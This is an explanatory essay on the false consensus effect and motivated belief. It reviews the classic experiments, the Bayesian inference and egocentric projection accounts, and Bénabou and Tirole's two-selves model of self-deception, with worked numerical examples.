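# Motivated beliefs and the false consensus effect: how people bend their beliefs about others' choices to justify what they prefer

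## The false consensus effect and the conflict behind motivated belief

The false consensus effect occurs when people who choose an option give higher estimates of how many others choose it than people who reject it do. Psychologists had noticed it by 1931, when Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport reported that students who admitted to more cheating also thought that more of their fellow students cheated. Researchers disagree about the cause of the effect, though few now doubt that it exists. One long-standing explanation is that people bend their beliefs about others to justify what they themselves want to do, while rival explanations don't involve this motive.

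Suppose a shopper gets home and finds that the cashier gave her twenty pounds too much. She would like to keep it, but at lunch last week nearly all her colleagues said they had once returned such money, and she doesn't want to be someone who keeps what most people return. She can return the money, or keep it and feel bad. She can also keep it, discount what her colleagues said, and come to believe that most people would do the same. This section is about that change in what she believes about other people.

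Her colleagues' remarks are social information, meaning evidence about what other people do or approve of. Her intrinsic preference, meaning what she would choose if others' choices did not influence her, is to keep the money.

### A gap between two groups

The false consensus effect is a difference between two groups' estimates, and a difference can exist whether or not either group is right. Suppose that 40% of all shoppers keep the extra money, and that a researcher asks both keepers and returners to guess the figure. The results might come out in any of these ways:

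| Keepers' average guess | Returners' average guess | Gap | False consensus effect? | Who is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 15 points | Yes | Keepers, too high |
| 40% | 25% | 15 points | Yes | Returners, too low |
| 30% | 15% | 15 points | Yes | Both, too low |
| 60% | 60% | None | No | Both, too high |

Keepers who guess that 30% of people are keepers think they are in a minority, and they underestimate how many people are like them. They still show the false consensus effect, because returners guess that the share of keepers is even lower.

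The name invites a different reading, and many accounts adopt it. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, a teaching text, define the effect as overestimating how far others share one's beliefs and behaviour. The research literature is stricter. Mullen, Atkins and colleagues (1985), in *The false consensus effect*, a meta-analysis that pooled the early experiments, wrote that the hypothesis has "no direct bearing" on whether people overestimate, underestimate or correctly estimate the support for their own choice. (A later paper credited that sentence to another review, and its authors had to issue a *Correction to Footnote 9/10*.)

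A group can also misjudge how common a view is when those who hold it and those who don't give the same estimates. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* found that people in all 11 countries it studied underestimated how many of their compatriots think climate change is partly caused by humans. The shortfall ranged from about 3 percentage points in India to 29 in China. Psychologists call such a shared misjudgement pluralistic ignorance. An average error like this doesn't show whether people who hold the view give higher estimates than people who don't.

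### The 1977 studies

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, which reports four studies of Stanford undergraduates. In the first study, 320 students each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice, with 80 students per story. In the first story, a customer decides whether to let a supermarket use their filmed praise in a television commercial. In the second, a class votes on whether to write term papers alone or in groups of three. In the third, a driver who was speeding receives a ticket full of mistakes and can pay the $20 fine or contest it in court. In the fourth, voters decide in a referendum whether to spend large sums on space exploration. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then said what they would do themselves.

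| Option | Students who chose it | Estimate by those who chose it | Estimate by those who rejected it | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the supermarket use the film | 66% | 75.6% | 57.3% | 18.3 |
| Write papers individually | 80% | 67.4% | 45.9% | 21.5 |
| Pay the fine | 46% | 71.8% | 51.7% | 20.1 |
| Vote against the space money | 40% | 47.9% | 39.0% | 8.9 |

All four gaps were statistically significant, but the estimates varied in how closely they matched what the students in the sample chose. Students who preferred to write alone underestimated their own side, putting it at 67% when it was 80%, yet this story produced the widest gap of the four. Supporters of the space programme were almost exactly right.

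Ross and colleagues then asked 80 students to place themselves in one of two categories on each of 35 questions, from shyness to a taste for brown bread, and to estimate how many college students belonged in each category. A question about the removal of President Nixon became unusable during the study. Of the other 34, 32 showed a difference in the predicted direction, though only about half of these differences were significant even by a lenient standard. Some of the largest differences were on political predictions. Students who expected a woman on the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of students also expected this, while those who did not expect it estimated that 35% did. Everyday activities such as playing tennis or giving blood showed almost no difference.

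On the bread question, people who preferred brown bread estimated that 52.5% of students did too, while people who preferred white bread estimated that 37.4% of students preferred brown. People have little obvious reason to want brown bread to be popular. If a 15-point gap can appear when people have nothing to excuse, motive cannot fully explain the false consensus effect, though it may add to the effect when money or rules are at stake.

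Answering questions about stories takes little effort, so the last two studies used a more demanding request. An experimenter asks a student to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that reads "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to count the people who comment. Students who refuse still get their course credit. In the hypothetical version, 104 students read about this request. Those who said they would agree estimated that 61.4% of their peers would too, and those who said they would refuse estimated 30.4%. In the real version, 80 students came to the laboratory, heard the request in person and ticked a box in private, believing that they were about to go out with the board. The estimates were almost the same, at 62.2% from the 48 who agreed and 33.0% from the 32 who refused. Exactly half the students asked to wear the "Repent" board agreed, so those who agreed greatly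 overestimated the share, at 63.5%, and those who refused greatly underestimated it, at 23.3%.

Ross and colleagues also had students rate the character of people who took each option, on traits such as cooperativeness or shyness. They added up how far each rating lay from "average", regardless of whether it was flattering. A high total means that the rater thinks the choice reveals a lot about the person. In the real sandwich-board study, students who had refused gave a total of 139.7 to the person who agreed and 106.8 to the person who refused. Students who had agreed gave totals of 120.1 and 125.3, respectively. So refusers thought that wearing the board revealed much more about a person than refusing did, while wearers saw little difference.

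People therefore tend to see their own choice as less revealing of character than the alternative, but this finding also comes from comparing groups. In the hypothetical version, the students who would wear the board rated the two choices as almost equally revealing. The pattern was also less consistent than the one in the estimates. In the first study, it was clear for the supermarket and term-paper stories, weak for the traffic ticket and not significant for the space referendum.

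The two findings are related. When Ross and colleagues controlled for how common each student thought the choices were, the link between a student's own choice and the character ratings shrank in every case. It remained significant in only two of the four stories and in neither sandwich-board study. Students who thought an act was common inferred little from it about the person. This would be convenient for the shopper, because if most people keep the money, keeping it is poor evidence that she is unusually dishonest.

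### How large the effect is and where it appears

Mullen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.31 between a person's own choice and their estimate. Squaring that figure shows that people's own choices account for about a tenth of the variation in estimates, which psychologists consider a moderate effect. The meta-analysis covered 115 tests, according to both its title and Zubrod and colleagues, who add that the tests came from 23 studies. Some later papers give the number as 155, which looks like a copied error.

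The same meta-analysis tested whether the order of the questions matters. If people adjust their estimates to fit a choice they have already declared, the gap should be wider when they declare the choice first. According to Zubrod and colleagues, the pooled results did not support that prediction, and the effect seemed, if anything, larger when people gave the estimate first. This is evidence against the idea that people make up a late excuse for the experimenter, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they bend their beliefs in private, because a person reading the supermarket story presumably knows what she would do well before she writes it down.

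*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on whether the effect holds beyond American students. The project repeated 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. About half of the participants read the supermarket story and the rest read the traffic-ticket story. Among the 7,205 people who answered the supermarket questions, those who would sign the release estimated that 69.2% of others would sign, while those who would refuse estimated 43.4%. For the traffic ticket, with 7,827 people, the figures were 72.5% and 48.8%. The two gaps were 1.18 and 0.95 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), both somewhat larger than in 1977. This was unusual for the project, in which the median effect fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. Every sample showed a significant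 gap on the supermarket story, and 93% did on the traffic ticket.

Klein and colleagues also compared samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries with samples from elsewhere, and found gaps of similar size in both. Choi and Cha (2019), in *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect*, found a large cultural difference in a smaller study. They gave the supermarket and term-paper stories to 49 Korean students and 52 American students of European descent. On the supermarket story, the gap between estimates was 39 points for the Koreans (71.5% against 32.2%) and 9 points for the Americans (78.6% against 69.7%).

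The American figure may be the unusual one, since Stanford students showed a gap of 18 points on the same story in 1977 and the 2018 replication found one of 26. In a questionnaire in the same paper, Koreans showed a larger effect on political predictions and personal problems but a smaller one on personality traits, which makes it harder to say that they show more of the effect in general. The effect seems to occur in very different societies, but how much its size depends on culture is much less clear.

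Choi and Cha compared each estimate with what the other students in the sample had chosen, and their results nearly match the invented table above. Among the Americans, those who refused to sign for the supermarket were about right, and those who signed guessed too high. Among the Koreans, signers guessed 24 points too high and refusers 18 points too low. On the term paper, both American groups thought group work was far more popular than it was.

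### What a motivated belief is, and what else could explain the gap

A motivated belief is one that a person holds partly because it is pleasant or useful, and not only because of the evidence. Such a belief can still be true. The shopper may be right to doubt her colleagues, since people do flatter themselves over lunch. Her doubt is motivated because she would not have reached it, or not so readily, if she had wanted to return the money. A motivated belief also differs from a lie, because the person really holds it. If the shopper told her husband that everybody keeps the money while thinking that most people return it, she would be making an excuse, and her belief would not have changed.

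Self-deception is bringing oneself to hold a motivated belief. The shopper might forget the lunch conversation, avoid the topic the next time it comes up, or decide that such talk doesn't matter much. Doing so protects her self-image, which is her view of her own character, and in particular of how moral she is.

This idea is older than the name of the effect. Ross and colleagues noted that earlier writers had mostly explained such biases by how they serve the person, above all by making their choice feel like a sensible response to the situation. They conceded that their own studies could not show whether people distort their estimates for that reason. They said the influence might also run the other way, with people choosing what they already believe to be common. For example, a student may agree to wear the board because they expect most others to wear it.

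They also offered several explanations for the same gap that don't involve motivation. People mostly know others who resemble them. Their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. And a story leaves out many details, so a reader who imagines a pushy man with a clipboard outside the supermarket will refuse to sign and expect others to refuse too.

Later work has narrowed the explanations to inference, egocentric projection and motive. On the inference account, a person's own choice is evidence about people in general, so keepers and returners have different evidence and ought to give different estimates. Robyn Dawes made this defence in 1989. *The Truly False Consensus Effect* (Krueger and Clement, 1994) contrasts this with the egocentric account, on which people give their own choice more weight than it deserves, even when they have nothing to gain. Both accounts describe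 social projection, which means using oneself as a basis for guessing about others, whether or not this is justified. The truly false consensus effect is the part of the gap between the two groups' estimates that exceeds what correct inference from all the available evidence would produce. On the motive account, people raise their estimate because a higher one excuses what they want to do.

All three accounts predict that keepers will give higher estimates than returners, so a gap like the ones from 1977 doesn't show which account is right. Their predictions differ when the temptation changes but the evidence stays the same. Suppose the shopper had received the right change but knew she would have kept any extra. The inference and egocentric accounts predict that her guess about how many people keep such money would be the same as before. The motive account predicts a lower guess, because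 she has less to excuse.

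## Two explanations without a motive: inference from oneself and egocentric projection

On the inference account, a shopper's own decision to keep or return the extra twenty pounds is one piece of evidence about what other people would do. The psychologist Robyn Dawes, who began defending this view in 1989, set out to show why even a single case should count as evidence.

### One's own choice as evidence

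Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, restated the argument with a bag of red and blue chips. Two people each draw one chip, without seeing the other's, and estimate what proportion of the chips are blue. One draws a blue chip and the other draws a red one. The person with the blue chip should give the higher estimate. If both gave the same estimate, their chips would have taught them nothing. But if the first chip teaches them nothing, the second can't either, and they could draw 100,000 chips without learning anything, which is absurd.

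How much higher depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the shopper has no idea how common keepers are. For simplicity, let the true share be 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, with each equally likely. She is nine times as likely to be a keeper herself if the share is 90% as she is if it is 10%. To apply Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, she multiplies the starting probability of each share by the chance of her own choice under that share, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

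| Possible share of keepers | Probability beforehand | Probability for a keeper | Probability for a returner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 4% | 36% |
| 30% | 20% | 12% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 20% | 28% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% | 36% | 4% |
| **Best estimate of the share** | **50%** | **66%** | **34%** |

If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, which statisticians call a uniform prior, the sums become integrals. Write θ for the share of people who choose option A. Someone who chooses A should estimate

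∫θ² dθ ÷ ∫θ dθ = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3,

and someone who chooses B should estimate

∫θ(1 − θ) dθ ÷ ∫(1 − θ) dθ = (1/6) ÷ (1/2) = 1/3.

This gap of 33 points is wider than the gap on any of the four stories from 1977. The two people can't both be right about the share, but each has reasoned correctly from what they know.

The gap is smaller when people know more beforehand. In general, it equals the variance of the prior (a measure of how widely the plausible shares are spread) divided by m(1 − m), where m is the average share a person expected beforehand. For the uniform prior this is 1/12 divided by 1/4, which gives 1/3 again. The gap is zero only when the variance is zero, so only someone who already knew the exact share would be right to ignore their own choice.

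Suppose a keeper and a returner both start from the uniform prior and learn what the same n other people did. Their estimates should then differ by 1/(n + 3).

| Other people whose choices both know | Correct gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.0 |

If the shopper learned over lunch that eight of nine colleagues had returned the money, she should estimate that 25% of people are keepers. A returner who learned the same thing should estimate 17%. The shopper's estimate is still higher than the returner's when both infer correctly, but she has no grounds for believing that most people would keep the money.

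### Objections to the argument, and what it leaves as bias

Dawes argued that a person's own choice is evidence about other people, even though it isn't drawn at random like a chip. If the shopper saw the customer in front of her pocket some extra change, she would slightly raise her estimate of how many people do this, and he saw no reason why she should learn less from her own choice. He also pointed out that people readily reason from the group to themselves. When they hear that a treatment works for most patients, they expect it to work for them. That inference relies on a correlation between how common something is and whether a given person shows it, and a correlation holds in both directions.

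Dawes found that his colleagues accepted the point only for tiny groups. In his example, three people answer yes or no to two statements, one about fearing that their ideas might become insects and the other about standing up for their rights. One of them endorses the first statement and two endorse the second. Suppose each person knows these numbers but not which statement each number belongs to. Someone who endorses a statement has a two-thirds chance of having endorsed the popular one, so their best estimate of its support is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. Someone who rejects it should estimate 4/9. The gap is only 11 percentage points because these people started out knowing more than someone with a uniform prior.

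People who reason this way have an average squared error of 2/81, or about 0.025, while people who ignore their own answers and always guess one half have an error of 1/36, or about 0.028. The two people who are in the majority on both statements do better by using their own answers, but the one who is in the minority on both does worse. A correct method can make people with unusual tastes less accurate every time they use it and still reduce the average error, because most people are in the majority on most questions.

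His colleagues said this worked only because each person made up a third of the group and so helped determine the percentage they were estimating. Dawes answered that the correlation is the same in a large group, such as three thousand people divided in the same proportions.

Dawes also responded to an argument he found in a 1987 review by Gary Marks and Norman Miller, that people must be biased because their errors lean towards their own choice, as they did with the sandwich board. He compared this to two researchers who each weigh five randomly chosen students to estimate the average weight at a college. Their method is unbiased, but a researcher who happens to get a heavy sample will usually guess too high. Estimates from a small sample err in the direction of that sample, and people who judge others by themselves are using their own choice as the sample.

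He also had evidence that people's own answers help them predict other people's. With Matthew Mulford, he asked students in Oregon to guess how most students at Berkeley had answered a personality questionnaire. The Oregon students tended to be right when they guessed that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they guessed that it disagreed. An earlier study by Stephen Hoch found that consumers gave their own answers too little weight when they predicted the results of a consumer survey. MBA students predicting the same results did not make this mistake, because their own tastes were the opposite of the consumers'. So people's own choices are useful evidence only about others who resemble them.

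Dawes conceded that people can be biased, and that a consensus effect is truly false when they give their own response too much weight, particularly compared with another person's. The truly false consensus effect is what remains after subtracting the gap that correct inference would produce. If the shopper estimates 60% after her lunch with nine colleagues, correct inference accounts for 25 points and something else must account for the other 35.

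The subtraction is hard to do with the 1977 studies, because nobody knows what the students believed about their peers beforehand. The 40-point gap for the "Repent" board is larger than the 33 points that a uniform prior allows, but this doesn't prove bias, because a student who expected either nearly everyone or nearly no one to wear the board would have a prior with more variance, and the correct gap would then be larger too. The calculation is easy only when everyone has the same information. If a keeper and a returner tell each other their choices, both know of one keeper and one returner, so they should agree. Any gap that remains between their estimates is false consensus. Engelmann and Strobel (2004), in *The False Consensus Effect*, use this case to define the effect as false when people give their own choice more weight than that of a stranger picked at random from the same group.

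On the inference account, people's beliefs about others can correlate with their own choices without influencing them, as the economist Vanberg (2019) shows with a model in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*. In the shopper's case, suppose that a society is equally likely to be lenient or strict. In a lenient society, 80% of people have an easy conscience and keep the money, and in a strict one 20% do. Everyone follows their conscience. Someone with an easy conscience should conclude that there is an 80% chance that the society is lenient, and so estimate that 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of people keep the money. Someone with a strict conscience should estimate 32%. Conscience produces both the choice and the belief, but an experimenter who saw the 36-point gap might think that the belief had produced the choice, or that the choice had produced a convenient belief.

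### How people could over-use themselves without wanting to

People rarely work through Bayes's rule in everyday life. Krueger and Clement argued that projection only mimics correct inference, and that quicker and less analytical thinking produces it. Marks and Miller's review covered four kinds of explanation for projection, which Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, summarise as selective exposure to similar people, the salience of one's own view, a belief that one's situation would affect others in the same way, and motive. Later work added explanations based on how people interpret questions and how they replace hard questions with easy ones.

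**Selective exposure.** People make friends with those who share their background and opinions. When the shopper is asked how many people keep extra change, she thinks of her friends, many of whom would keep it, and answers as though they were a fair sample of the country. Consulting friends is reasonable, but Proto and Sgroi (2011) pointed out in *False Consensus in Economic Agents* that it is a mistake to treat them as independent observations. Ten people who became friends because they think alike provide much less information about the country than ten strangers would.

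Galesic and colleagues asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as whether they smoked, believed in God or had given to charity in the past month. The participants then estimated how common each was in the United States and among the adults they had met face to face at least twice that year. Differences between groups in their estimates for the country correlated at 0.89 with the differences in their estimates for acquaintances, as one would expect if people judge the country by their acquaintances. But people might also project onto their acquaintances, and the study had no independent record of what those acquaintances did.

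The same study raises a problem of measurement. Galesic and colleagues assumed that people try to recall everyone they know who fits the question and always miss some. Suppose that half of a keeper's friends are keepers, that 30% of a returner's friends are keepers, and that everyone recalls four fifths of the people they are asked to count. The gap then depends on which group the researcher asks about:

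| Question to keepers | Question to returners | Keepers' implied estimate | Returners' implied estimate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many keep? | How many keep? | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| How many return? | How many keep? | 60% | 24% | 36 |
| How many keep? | How many return? | 40% | 44% | −4 |
| How many do each? | How many do each? | 50% | 30% | 20 |

In the third row, the effect is reversed, and keepers seem to think that keeping is rarer than returners think it is. Psychologists call this false uniqueness. It also appeared in the real answers. People who had lacked money for food in the past year gave lower estimates than others when asked how many people had lacked it, and higher estimates when asked how many had not. Most research asks both groups the same question, as Ross and colleagues did in 1977, and the two usual formats gave similar gaps. The reversal therefore does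 little to undermine the older findings, but it shows that imperfect memory and a change of wording can change the gap substantially without any motive.

**Salience of one's own option.** The shopper has just imagined, in some detail, keeping the money, but she has imagined returning it only briefly or not at all. When she judges how common each act is, examples of keeping come to mind more easily, so she infers that keeping is more common. Ross and colleagues borrowed this idea from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had shown that people often judge frequency by how easily they can think of examples.

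People who choose differently may have construed the question differently. For example, two people might each lose their temper about once a week and believe that most others do too. Both answer a questionnaire item on whether they "often" lose their temper. One takes "often" to mean weekly, answers yes, and estimates that most people would too. The other takes it to mean daily, answers no, and estimates that few people would say yes. Their answers show a consensus effect even though they hold the same beliefs about their own tempers and other people's.

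Thomas Gilovich tested this explanation in the four studies of *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990). In the first, the effect was larger on questions that left more room for interpretation. In the second, he gave some people a general version of a question and others a specific version, and the general version produced the larger effect. This is stronger evidence because only the room for interpretation changed, not the topic. The last two studies showed that people who made different choices had interpreted the options in ways that fitted those choices, and that people he led to interpret the options in the same way tended to choose the same one. Interpretation can therefore shape both a person's own choice and their estimate of what others would choose. But it can also serve a motive, since a person who wants to keep the money might interpret the situation in a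 way that makes keeping it look normal. Gilovich's results don't rule out such a motive, although his explanation doesn't require one.

People may expect others to choose as they did because they attribute their own choice to the situation. Someone who refuses to sign the supermarket's release may explain that the man in the suit filmed her without asking. These circumstances would be the same for anyone, so she expects others to refuse too. Someone who signs might say that the request was harmless, and expect most people to see that. Each of them treats a personal reaction as a feature of the situation. Galesic and colleagues observed that this seems to conflict with another well-known finding, that people tend to explain their own behaviour by the situation but other people's by their character. The two are compatible if people think of the situation when they predict what others will do,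 and of character when they explain what someone unlike them has already done.

**Substituting one's own attitude.** People asked what the average student thinks about a change to health insurance may instead answer a much easier question, what they think of it themselves, and report the result as the average student's view. Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. *It's Probably Mine* argues that relying on oneself is often sensible because it reduces the work of judging others when time, attention or information is short. The estimate then follows the person's own attitude because that attitude was readily available, whether or not it is welcome.

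### Brain activity when people judge themselves and others

In *Default egocentrism*, Welborn, Dieffenbach and Lieberman (2023) looked for signs of such substitution in the brain. They scanned 28 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and could use the data from 23. Each student rated 30 political and social issues, such as abortion rights and the privatisation of Medicare, from 0 (complete opposition) to 100 (complete support). They rated each issue once for themselves and once for the ordinary student at their university. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.70. On average, the students' estimates were 11 points closer to their own position than the sample's actual views were.

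The researchers focused on the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active when people think about themselves or about other minds. They trained a computer program on 20 students at a time to sort patterns of activity there into support, neutrality and opposition, then tested it on the other three. In the most important test, they trained the program on the students' own attitudes and had it sort the attitudes students ascribed to others. If people use the same patterns for their own attitudes and for those they ascribe to others, the program should do better than chance.

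| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attitudes | Own attitudes | 41.9% | 37.2% |
| Others' attitudes | Others' attitudes | 38.0% | 34.1% |
| Own attitudes | Others' attitudes | 39.7% | 36.2% |
| Others' attitudes | Own attitudes | 40.4% | 35.4% |

It did, but only by three to five points. The program also identified only 14% of the cases in which students themselves opposed something. It did better on issues where students thought others agreed with them, which Welborn and colleagues took as a hint that the overlap contributes to projection. They tested this relationship across 30 issues, and it was not quite significant by one of their three measures.

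The study supports the idea that people represent their own and others' attitudes in partly similar ways, but it can't show that they start from their own attitude and transfer it to others. Welborn and colleagues acknowledged that students might instead have taken their attitudes from their group, or that the attitudes and the brain patterns might have developed together. They also thought that a program that works across different people probably detects something basic, such as whether a thought is positive or negative. If so, part of the overlap may only mean that approval produces similar brain patterns whether people attribute it to themselves or to others.

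The results also fit the inference account, since a student who used her own attitude as evidence about others would have to call it to mind too. The researchers did not vary what the students had to gain from any answer, so the scans can't rule out a motive. Two earlier studies from the same group had examined how motivated processes might contribute to the effect, and the researchers presented the overlap as a different way the effect could arise.

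### What each account predicts

The two accounts differ most clearly when people get better information. They give the same prediction when only a person's self-image is at stake.

| What changes | Inference | Egocentric projection |
|---|---|---|
| People learn what many others chose | The gap shrinks almost to nothing | The gap shrinks too little |
| A researcher pays for accurate estimates | No change, if people already reason correctly | The gap shrinks if people were merely saving effort, and persists if they don't notice the bias |
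| An answer becomes more or less flattering to the estimator | No change | No change |

Vanberg's version of the inference account predicts that the effect should disappear when people repeat a task and learn how others behave. The egocentric mechanisms don't all have the same remedy. Data from a fair sample should correct the bias caused by an unusual circle of friends, but bias caused by a vague question calls for clearer wording. The experimental results are also mixed. Krueger and Clement found that the bias persisted when people had information about others, while Engelmann and Strobel found that it disappeared when people saw others' choices plainly and returned when they had to work them out.

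A more recent result favours inference. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), 73 participants alternated between making their own choices and learning to predict another person's. If they had projected, the preferences that guided their predictions should have correlated with their own. The eight correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.20, and none was significant. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a weak tendency, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people project automatically, whatever else they know. It is also easier to predict one person whose choices can be observed than to guess a percentage for a whole population.

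Proto and Sgroi tested whether people overestimate how similar others are to them even when they are paid for accuracy. They asked 154 students at the University of Warwick about their height, weight, happiness, politics and brand of mobile phone, and about a hypothetical choice between two restaurants. The students then estimated how they compared with others at the university, or how many others had made the same choice. One randomly selected estimate earned £5 if it was within 10% of the correct answer. Students still saw the population as more like themselves than it was. Compared with short students, tall students thought others were taller, even though height is easy to see.

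Proto and Sgroi considered whether very tall or very happy people might be more noticeable, which would distort everyone's estimates in the same way. They found no sign of this except for extreme right-wing views. They also concluded that lack of information doesn't explain the bias well, since people can see how tall others are. Their result suggests that a modest bonus does not remove the bias, but it can't show whether the bonus reduced it, because all the students in the main experiment were eligible for one.

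The prediction about self-image needs a careful test. Suppose that the shopper uses a self-checkout machine, which hands out too much change with nobody watching. She may now be more tempted to keep the money, but she knows that everyone else would be too. In Vanberg's model, if a quarter of people would keep the machine's money whatever their conscience, the correct estimate of the share who would keep it rises from 68% to 76% for someone with an easy conscience and from 32% to 49% for someone with a strict one. Choices and beliefs both move towards keeping the money, as they would if people were excusing themselves, even though nobody has deceived themselves. To separate motive from inference, an experimenter has to change what the estimator stands to gain without changing the situation of the people she is judging.

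Those who favour the inference account can argue that no motive is needed to explain the gap, which would exist even if everyone were honest and reasoned perfectly. Three of the four stories from 1977 produced gaps of about 20 points, which is correct for people who start from a uniform prior and know only two other people's choices besides their own. Stanford students knew far more than that about their fellow students in general, but perhaps not much more about how those students would respond to a man with a film crew outside a supermarket.

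The best argument for egocentric projection is that the gap also appears where people have little to excuse, as with brown bread in 1977. Similarly, few students probably had any need to believe that others were as tall as they were. Whatever produces the gap in these cases presumably also affects answers to questions about keeping money, so a gap there is no evidence that people are excusing their choice.

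## Bénabou and Tirole's model of self-deception

If the shopper bends her beliefs to excuse keeping the money, she has to mislead herself. She must know what her colleagues said in order to hide it from herself, but she can't be deceived if she knows it. Jean-Paul Sartre thought that self-deception required a person to know and not know the same thing at once. Psychologists writing in 1979 included this contradiction in their definition of a self-deceiver as someone who holds two contradictory beliefs, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware.

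The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2002), in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, explained how the same person can both know something and not know it. In their model, today's self knows it, but a later self, who has only what she remembers, does not. The model concerns people's beliefs about their own abilities, not about other people's choices, so using it to explain the false consensus effect is an extension.

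### A game between two selves

Suppose a student plans to spend next month revising for a scholarship exam. She values the scholarship at 10 and the effort of revising at −3. Today she may get a poor mark on a practice paper. If she revises, her chance of winning is 0.8 without a poor mark and 0.4 with one. If she doesn't revise, she can't win.

She also has a present bias, meaning that she gives extra weight to whatever happens now. Bénabou and Tirole represent this with a number β, which multiplies all future costs and benefits. Let β be 0.6. (Their model also includes ordinary discounting of the future, which this example leaves out.)

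Today, the revision and the scholarship are both in the future, so the bias shrinks them equally. Even after a poor mark, revising looks worthwhile, because 0.4 × 10 = 4 is more than 3. Next month the effort will be immediate but the scholarship will still be in the future, so the scholarship will count for only 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and she will give up. Today's self expects this and would rather her later self didn't know about the mark. If β were 1, the two selves would agree about what to do, and the later self could only gain from knowing.

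Today's self doesn't want unlimited optimism either. If the later self would believe anything, the best estimate to give her would be 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.67, because that much optimism exactly offsets the present bias. A higher estimate could lead her to revise when the effort wasn't worth it.

The chance that she recalls the bad news next month is λ. She has a natural rate of recall, which she can change with some effort. She might throw the paper away, avoid the friend who always asks about marks, or spend an evening finding fault with the examiner. The model works even if people can't erase a memory at will, as long as they can go over good news more often than bad. Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can lose memories but not invent them, so a student who remembers a poor mark can be sure that she got one.

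A student who remembers no poor marks can't be sure she never got one, because she knows she tends to forget them. Psychologists call this knowledge of one's own mind metacognition. In the lecture series *Croyances Individuelles*, Bénabou (2017) distinguished knowing that you forget selectively from knowing what you forgot. The later self knows only the first, so a person can deceive herself without holding two contradictory beliefs at once.

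### How far the later self can trust her memory

Let q be the chance that no bad news came, and suppose that q = 0.5 and λ = 0.2. Out of 100 students like this one, 50 get no poor mark and so remember none. The other 50 get a poor mark, and 40 of them forget it. That leaves 90 students with no bad memory, of whom only 50 really had no bad news. The reliability of having no bad memory is therefore 50/90, or 56%. In general it is

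r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ)).

If she always recalls bad news, λ and r are both 1, so having no bad memory proves that nothing bad happened. If she never recalls it, r equals q, and having no bad memory gives her no new information.

The later self then averages the two possible chances of success, weighting them by r and 1 − r. With r = 0.56, she puts her chance at 0.56 × 0.8 + 0.44 × 0.4 = 0.62. She compares 0.6 × 10 × 0.62 = 3.72 with the cost of 3.

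| Memory next month | Reliability of no bad memory | Estimated chance of success | Present value of the prize | Decision (cost 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the poor mark | – | 40% | 2.4 | Gives up |
| Recalls no poor mark, q = 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 3.7 | Revises |
| Recalls no poor mark, q = 0.1 | 12% | 45% | 2.7 | Gives up |

Self-deception works in the second row even though the student knows all about her habit. She discounts her clean memory, but she still revises. From today's point of view, each poor mark she forgets gains her 4 − 3 = 1 next month, which is worth 0.6 to her now. Lowering her recall from 1 to 0.2 is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and she will do it if it takes less than that in trouble and effort.

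In the third row, poor marks are so common that a student who remembers none suspects she has forgotten one, and she gives up. Forgetting therefore gains her nothing. It also harms a student who really had no poor mark. Her chance was 80%, but she gives up too because she can't tell whether she had no poor mark or forgot one. Bénabou and Tirole compare her to a ruler whose entourage dares not bring him bad news.

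This result depends on how far she allows for her own forgetting. Bénabou and Tirole also considered people who allow for only part of it, which means multiplying (1 − q)(1 − λ) by a number between 0 and 1. In the third row, a student who allowed for a quarter of it would put her chance at 54% and would revise. One who allowed for none of it would trust her memory completely.

When people allow fully for their own forgetting, their errors cancel out on average. In the example with q = 0.5, the 40 students who forgot a poor mark overestimate their chance by 22 points, the 50 who never had one underestimate it by 18, and the other 10 are right. But nearly everyone can still believe they are slightly better than average without breaking Bayes's rule. If q is 0.3 and λ is 0.1, the average chance of success is 52%, while 93 students in 100 remember no poor mark and put their own chance at 53%.

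### Honesty and denial as habits that sustain themselves

A person's current self decides how much to forget based on how much her later self will trust her memory, and her later self decides how much to trust it based on how much she usually forgets. In an equilibrium, each decision is the best response to the other, and the model can have more than one equilibrium.

Suppose q is still 0.5 and the student doesn't yet know how much effort the revision will take. The effort will be 3 with a probability of one quarter and 4.5 with a probability of three quarters. After a poor mark, the prize is worth only 4 on average, so revising gains her 1 if the effort is 3, as before, and loses her 0.5 if it is 4.5.

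| Her habit | Value of the prize with no bad memory | What she does with no bad memory | Average gain from forgetting a poor mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always remembers | 4.8 | Revises at either cost | 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125 |
| Forgets four times in five | 3.7 | Revises only if the cost is 3 | 0.25 × 1 = +0.25 |

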